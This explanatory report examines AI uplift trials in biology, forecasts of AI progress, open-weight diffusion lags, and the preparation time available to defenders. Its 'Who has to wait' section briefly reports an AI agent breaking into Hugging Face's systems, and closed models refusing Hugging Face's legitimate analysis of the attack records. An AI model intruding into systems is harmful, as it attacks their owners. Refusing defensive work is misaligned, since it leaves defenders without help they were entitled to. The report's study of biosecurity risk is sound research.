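| Help | Participants | Average critical mistakes |
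|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet, though each of its protocols had at least one critical mistake. People with Opus 4.6 made more mistakes than people with the older Opus 4.5. But each of these groups had ten people, and one had four days to fit in the work while the other had three, so the difference is more likely to be noise than a real decline.

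Two later exercises paired each biologist with a specialist in using language models and asked for a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. In the first, which used Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams took two (16 hours), which would make them about 36 times as fast.

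That figure is an estimate, because no team worked without the model. In the second exercise, with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the specialist teams did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so the change in order means little. Both results suggest that a trained biologist with a good model and a skilled partner can do respectable planning in a neighbouring field.

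Trained scientists have also tested a model's suggestions in the lab. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory protocol over several rounds of experiments. In each round, the model proposed changes and analysed the results. However, there seems to be no published trial that compares trained scientists' lab work with and without a model.

### Why bench work gains less than written work

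A model's output is nearly the finished product in a written task, but in laboratory work someone still has to carry out the instructions, and part of the skill this takes is tacit. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video shows what the hands are doing.

Tacit skill was easier to acquire in some tasks than in others, though. Experts had expected beginners to find cell culture difficult because a mentor usually teaches sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells. But more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a model.

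Beginners also have to know what to ask. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could analyse images and might have identified what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that four hours of training may have been too little.

Wrong advice does more harm at the laboratory bench, where it can waste days. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others built on them, so people's impressions of a model are unreliable. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that the specialists might just be worse at spotting errors there. In the laboratory trial, the model group thought less of the models' help in the eighth week than in the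 second, while the internet group, which had not acted on a model's advice, grew more convinced that models would have helped.

Time and equipment also matter. A failed experiment uses up part of the trial's eight weeks, while a bad paragraph takes a minute to rewrite. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because it provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Hong and colleagues did not test whether models help a beginner working alone to obtain these.

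### Was missing information the obstacle?

Sceptics can read the laboratory trial as support for 1a3orn's blocker principle. The beginners had an excellent source of information and did no better, so something other than information must have been holding them back.

But the model group often had wrong information. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, the only one in which the model group fell behind at the final step. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which requires only a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

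The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implies. If all 60 people had made workable choices and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench, but it suggests that bad advice held people back about as much as poor bench skills did. Bench skills still mattered a lot, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

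The trial also lacked a comparison that the sceptics' conclusion needs. It compared beginners using the internet with beginners using the internet and a model that made mistakes. A third group, given correct instructions written by a specialist for that laboratory, would show how much beginners could do with information alone. If that group also failed, better models of the same kind would be unlikely to help. If it did well, its success rate would show how much room for improvement is left.

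### Was the trial out of date?

The opposite response is that the trial tested old models. It ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. According to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Participants could use new models as they came out, but they had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. By June 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index was about 15 points above that of o3, one of the strongest models available from the start of the trial.

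Rodriguez and colleagues found some support for this objection. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better. Better advice on choosing materials should get more beginners to the hands-on stage. That doesn't mean many more would finish all three tasks, and the errors Anthropic saw in Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 were still the kind beginners miss.

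A model's age is not enough by itself to dismiss a trial's results. Any trial that lasts for months will have tested an old model by the time it is published, so no such trial could change the mind of someone who rejects results for that reason.

### Repeating the trial

A better way to settle both arguments is to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, using the same tasks, type of participant and marking. If success at the bench rises along with the models' test scores, wrong or missing information was a large part of the problem. If only the test scores rise, the remaining obstacles are probably skill, time or the way people use the models. Each round needs its own internet group, because search engines and online videos change too.

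The co-author writing for METR proposes a trial every six months, or a continuous one that recruits new participants as models come out. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, and adding another model to a trial costs little. Finding people who can run a trial well is a bigger obstacle than cost, and the first took four people more than a year to set up and run. Developers may also leave gaps in the series, since Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

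A repeat of the same size would detect a big change but could easily miss a small one. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of a model group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. By the rule of thumb, distinguishing 7% from the original 5.2% would take about 2,800 people per group. Detecting the difference between the internet group's 6.6% and the 27% that forecasters first expected would take only about 55 per group. Counting how many steps people complete would make a repeat more sensitive, because far more people get partway than finish.

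None of the trials above tested a local model separately, and there seems to be no published trial of one. There is little published trial evidence for large open-weight models either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven developers and listed a controlled trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu (now Z.ai), which all release open weights. Meta's notes on its open-weight Llama 4 mention a trial with beginners but give no numbers.

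The laboratory trial was out of date for people using the best closed models by the time its results came out, but it had tested roughly the level of ability that people could soon run at home. That month, an open model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card came close to o3 on Epoch AI's index. The safety filters were also off in the trial, as they can be at home. A local model would probably have helped the beginners less than o3 did, because small models know fewer facts than their overall scores suggest.

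Trials of closed models could therefore give early warning of what local models will do for people, as long as the results come out before local models catch up. The warning matters more for open-weight models, because the proposal published by METR assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but developers can't do that to copies people have already downloaded.

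## Forecasts of when expert-level help will be widely available

People who forecast when AI will offer expert-level scientific help may mean different events. One may mean the day a frontier model first matches specialists on some task. Another may mean the day a model on an ordinary computer does, or the day untrained people get results with AI. These events can be years apart. A frontier model had matched a top team of virologists on a written test by April 2025, but beginners who used models of that generation in a laboratory that summer did no better overall than beginners with only the internet.

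Most published forecasts are about frontier models, which are the easiest to score, and most of them were too low. Only one large set of forecasts about beginners has a known outcome, and those forecasts were too high.

### Forecasts about frontier models

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would beat the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

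The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to test OpenAI's o3, and found that it matched a top team by April 2025. The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late, although the question was about beating the best team and o3 had only matched a top one. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, from the winter of 2025–26, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were by then outperforming human experts on the test.

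AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were even worse. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, came out in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes this comparison in a review of 18 months of forecasts. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly.

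Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. In August 2025 Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026. They already scored 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for such misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

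Forecasts for a single year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right on one other benchmark and fairly close on two more, but it was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. The 40% forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the score that Todd, one of the more optimistic members of a different panel, expected for the end of 2026. Panels can differ this much, so it matters which one a quoted forecast comes from.

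Company leaders' forecasts look good in Todd's review because it measures how far off they were. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true a few months late is a miss, even though Todd's review would treat it as nearly right. Four of the five predictions the ledger had settled by August were misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five is too few to support a general conclusion, and the ledger covers only the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the most extreme.

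### Scoring Amodei's forecast of 2023

Amodei's two-to-three-year window ran from July 2025 to July 2026 and has closed. He predicted "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing expert steps in harmful biological work if developers added no safeguards. Developers did add safeguards, and a risk can be substantial without coming true, so no outcome could have clearly proved him wrong.

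His forecast holds up well for written knowledge, since o3 matched the virologists three months before his forecast window opened. The evidence available by July 2026 was much weaker for complete help, meaning everything a beginner lacks. In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, every protocol that biologists wrote with the company's best model had at least one critical mistake. The laboratory trial with beginners found no significant benefit, but it tested models from the very start of his window.

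In a broader, less often quoted forecast from the same testimony, Amodei expected that within two to three years AI might produce "extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines". That hadn't happened by July 2026. It happened in mathematics two or three months later, but in theoretical physics, according to Chandra and colleagues, agents still hadn't led a comparable breakthrough in October. Todd's rule of thumb amounts to multiplying a company leader's forecast by one to three. Applied to Amodei's forecast, it gives a range from July 2025 to July 2032, which is too wide to help planners much.

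### Forecasts about people

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the survey about beginners in the laboratory, but there the forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Their median forecast of how many people with models would complete the core tasks was about five times too high. The two groups of forecasters weren't the same, but both included superforecasters and biosecurity experts.

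One explanation is that people find it hard to separate a model's skill from its usefulness. By the second survey, models had already matched virologists on written tests, so it was natural to expect them to help beginners. But Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that such tests leave out important physical obstacles, which are the main reason some people doubt that models help much.

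After learning the result, the forecasters sharply lowered their expectations for later repeats of the trial. Parry and colleagues report that the middle half of forecasts for the success rate of a group with models ran from 6% to 7.5% for a 2026 repeat and from 8% to 15% for one in 2030. In a group of 77, as in the original trial, only a result of five successes would fall within the 2026 range. The forecasts agree so closely partly because the forecasters had seen each other's estimates. They may have overcorrected, because models have improved a lot since the trial and the same kinds of people were far too cautious about the virology test.

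### The case for faster progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the most detailed case that frontier models will soon improve even faster. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The group argues that AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI, so extrapolating from past trends will underestimate future progress.

The best evidence that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The group calculates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. The term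 means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

The group's record is good. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

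But the group's dates move a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) considers an easier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of new measurements and partly because he lowered the time horizon such an AI would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by about six months.

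Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This measure is closer to what they want to predict but less relevant to laboratory science, where an experiment can take weeks however fast the programmer is.

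Faster research inside the leading companies would bring forward the date when a frontier model reaches expert level. It would also lengthen the lag before open models reach that level if open developers lacked equally good AI researchers.

### The case for slow use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that a new ability takes a long time to affect the economy because companies have to build products with it, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed the world. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

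The economic record so far supports them. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now. But AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply the same argument to misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Neither does a student with a good local model. At least in biology, their main obstacles are getting materials and equipment and learning the practical skills. A hospital laboratory faces those obstacles as well as institutional ones, so the same model could be useful to a lone enthusiast long before it changes how the hospital works.

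The two sides disagree most about whether more capable AI will remove these obstacles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the models' abilities do. They contrast this view with the belief that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. The evidence so far doesn't rule out a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 followed by years of slow adoption, so both sides could be right for a while. The case for slow adoption is harder to check because its proponents mostly describe what will limit the pace and don't give dates.

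### A forecast for an ordinary laptop

Few people have published a date for local models. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, published in June 2026, Saagar Pateder predicts that a model running on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory will match Claude Fable 5 by early 2029. Pateder starts from the trend in benchmark scores, assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, and then estimates when a model that good will be small enough for an ordinary laptop. Pateder also assumes that laptops won't improve, and considers this conservative.

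A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about 12 billion weights according to Epoch AI's formula, or fewer if other programs are using some of the memory. Under the densing law, the number of weights needed for a given level of performance falls about 500-fold between June 2026 and early 2029. The forecast is therefore consistent with the law if Fable 5 has no more than about six trillion weights, roughly twice as many as Kimi K3 has.

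The wait of more than two and a half years is long by past standards. Hunyuan 4B, which could run on a laptop, matched o1-mini on GPQA-Diamond after 11 months. But that was one test of exam-style questions, and Pateder's forecast covers a whole index. Pateder expects performance in real use to catch up 6 to 12 months later, in the second half of 2029 or early 2030.

Matching Fable 5 isn't the same as matching an expert, because a weaker model is enough for some scientific tasks and Fable 5 itself isn't good enough for others. Pateder notes that once a model is good enough for a task, a smarter one is no more useful, and finds Fable 5 no better than its predecessors at planning a dinner.

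The table sorts the main forecasts by the event they are about.

| Event | Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Amodei, 2023: models supply every missing expert step | July 2025 to July 2026 | Expert level on a written test by April 2025, complete help not shown |
| Frontier model | AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous mathematics problem | About 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |
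| Frontier model | Williams and colleagues' survey, 2025: AI beats the best virology team on a written test | After 2030 | Matched a top team by April 2025 |
| Frontier model | Todd, 2025: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Frontier model | Lifland and colleagues, 2026: superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Open |
| Local model | Pateder, 2026: 16-gigabyte device matches Claude Fable 5 | Early 2029 | Open |
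| Untrained people | Parry and colleagues' survey: beginners with 2025 models complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Untrained people | The same survey, after the result: beginners with 2030 models | 11% | Open |

### A worked timeline

A forecast of when untrained people will get expert-level help from their own copy of a model requires estimates of when frontier models will reach that level, how long local models will take to match them, and how much longer it will take people to use those models well. One example is well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, with a standard of at least nine correct answers out of ten on problems like those Chandra and colleagues collected.

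The date when a frontier model first met the standard is nearly certain. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got 49 of the 50 problems right. Claude Fable 5 might have met the standard earlier, so the range starts in June.

A reasonable range for the local lag is 9 to 24 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests, and fitting a model on one gaming card has added another three to nine months. Together these give 11 to 19 months, but the range here is wider at both ends because nobody has measured the lag for this kind of work. The lag could well be long, since the problems draw on knowledge of the physics literature, which small models lack.

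Estimates of the delay before real use are mostly guesswork. Pateder's figure of 6 to 12 months is a starting point, but the delay in biology has already been longer. More than 19 months after o3 matched the virologists, there seems to be no published trial in which models clearly helped beginners succeed in the laboratory. Calculations are easier to check than experiments, so 6 to 36 months seems a fair range.

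| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model meets the standard | June 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Lag to a local model | 9 months | 15 months | 24 months |
| Delay before untrained people use it well | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Result | September 2027 | May 2029 | September 2031 |

The early and late columns assume that every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about spring 2028 to the start of 2031. But they may not be independent. For example, if benchmarks overstate what small models can do, both the lag and the delay before real use will be longer than they seem.

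The local lag already includes the open-weight lag, because it runs from the first closed model to the first local one. Adding six months for open-weight models would count that lag twice and move the middle date from May to November 2029.

The delay before real use affects the forecast most. Moving it from its early to its late value, with the other inputs at their middle values, shifts the forecast date by 30 months. The same change shifts it by 15 months for the local lag and by three months for the frontier date. A good trial of what people do with small models would therefore help more than better measurements of how far those models trail the frontier.

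The date also depends on who is using the assistant. A physicist who can check the answers could skip most of the last delay and have a useful local assistant by around November 2027. Anyone willing to use a closed model through its developer's service doesn't have to wait, because GPT-6 Astra already solves these problems for a few dollars each.

The frontier date could easily become the largest source of uncertainty for an ability that frontier models don't have yet, such as choosing a worthwhile research question. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do this in AI research by the end of 2027. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend for predicting the results of experiments, which is only one part of the skill, doesn't come close to its limit until late 2030. The difference of about three years is larger than the whole range for the delay before real use.

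All these dates also depend on somebody publishing the weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios from July 2026, describes a fictional Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos. The model is released openly in one scenario, but in another it stays inside companies and government ministries, and the public hears only rumours. If every developer kept its models private in this way, past lags would not help predict when the next ability will reach home computers.

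### Using the time

AISI calls the interval between a frontier model and its open equivalent "preparation time" and puts it at four to seven months for cyber skills. During that time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. AISI warns that its figure can't be applied to other fields.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for a similar idea. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so governments can hope to keep track of the few companies that do it. Restricting a fixed ability means watching more and more people, because reproducing it gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear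 weapon needs less and less uranium, until governments must suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner's buffer can start before any model has the ability, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. Developers can therefore lengthen it by delaying wide availability, and forecasters can lengthen it by giving earlier warning. Past forecasts have erred in both directions, with different consequences for preparation. Anyone who trusted the experts' dates for the virology test would have planned on more than five years of preparation and had none. The forecasts for beginners would have led people to prepare for a danger that was slower to arrive than predicted, which wastes money but leaves the defences in place.

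The work Toner has in mind for biology includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for disease outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antivirals. In forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. With both strong safeguards on closed models and mandatory screening by DNA companies, the estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. The safeguards work only while the strongest models stay closed, but screening continues to work after open models catch up.

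Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience over restriction, because they think limiting access gains a few months at most. Toner is a little more sympathetic to delay and approves of companies keeping new abilities private for a while. Toner also warns that the approach could fail if AI advances so fast that several dangers arrive at once, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more capable.

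### Who has to wait

A lag of so many months doesn't mean that everyone waits that long. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates three quantities that people often confuse:

- the time between the releases of a closed model and a comparable open one
- the time a particular group takes to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft and resellers
- the time defenders take to turn access into working protection

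Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A small hospital could therefore download the weights the day they were released and still be unable to use them.

Withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

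Commey's model treats the waiting time for a substitute for a withheld AI model as random, with a constant chance of success at any moment. In the main example, well-resourced attackers wait an average of 12.6 months and defenders 17.1, so withholding gives those attackers a head start of 4.5 months. This doesn't settle whether to release the AI model, because a public release helps casual attackers most, since they have few other ways to get the capability.

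Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards are best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31%, permanent control by the developer in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and nobody has measured most of the inputs. Permanent control is best in 32% of cases with a wider range of assumptions and in 8% with a narrower range.

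The formula for early access is more useful, because it relates the length of a head start to the speed of the defenders:

chance that defenders are ready in time = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the time until public release, in years. Defenders are ready in time if they finish before either the attackers or the public have the ability. The table uses Commey's example value of 0.95 for λ and, for τ, AISI's four and seven months until an open model arrives.

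| Defenders' average time to deploy | 4 months | 7 months | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 13% | 20% | 34% |

Defenders who need two years on average have about a one-in-three chance of being ready in time even if no public release ever comes, because attackers can find other routes in the meantime. Defenders who need five months have a better chance, even with a window of only four months before public release. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks, but a new antiviral or a national screening system takes years, so work on those would have to begin while the ability is still only a forecast.
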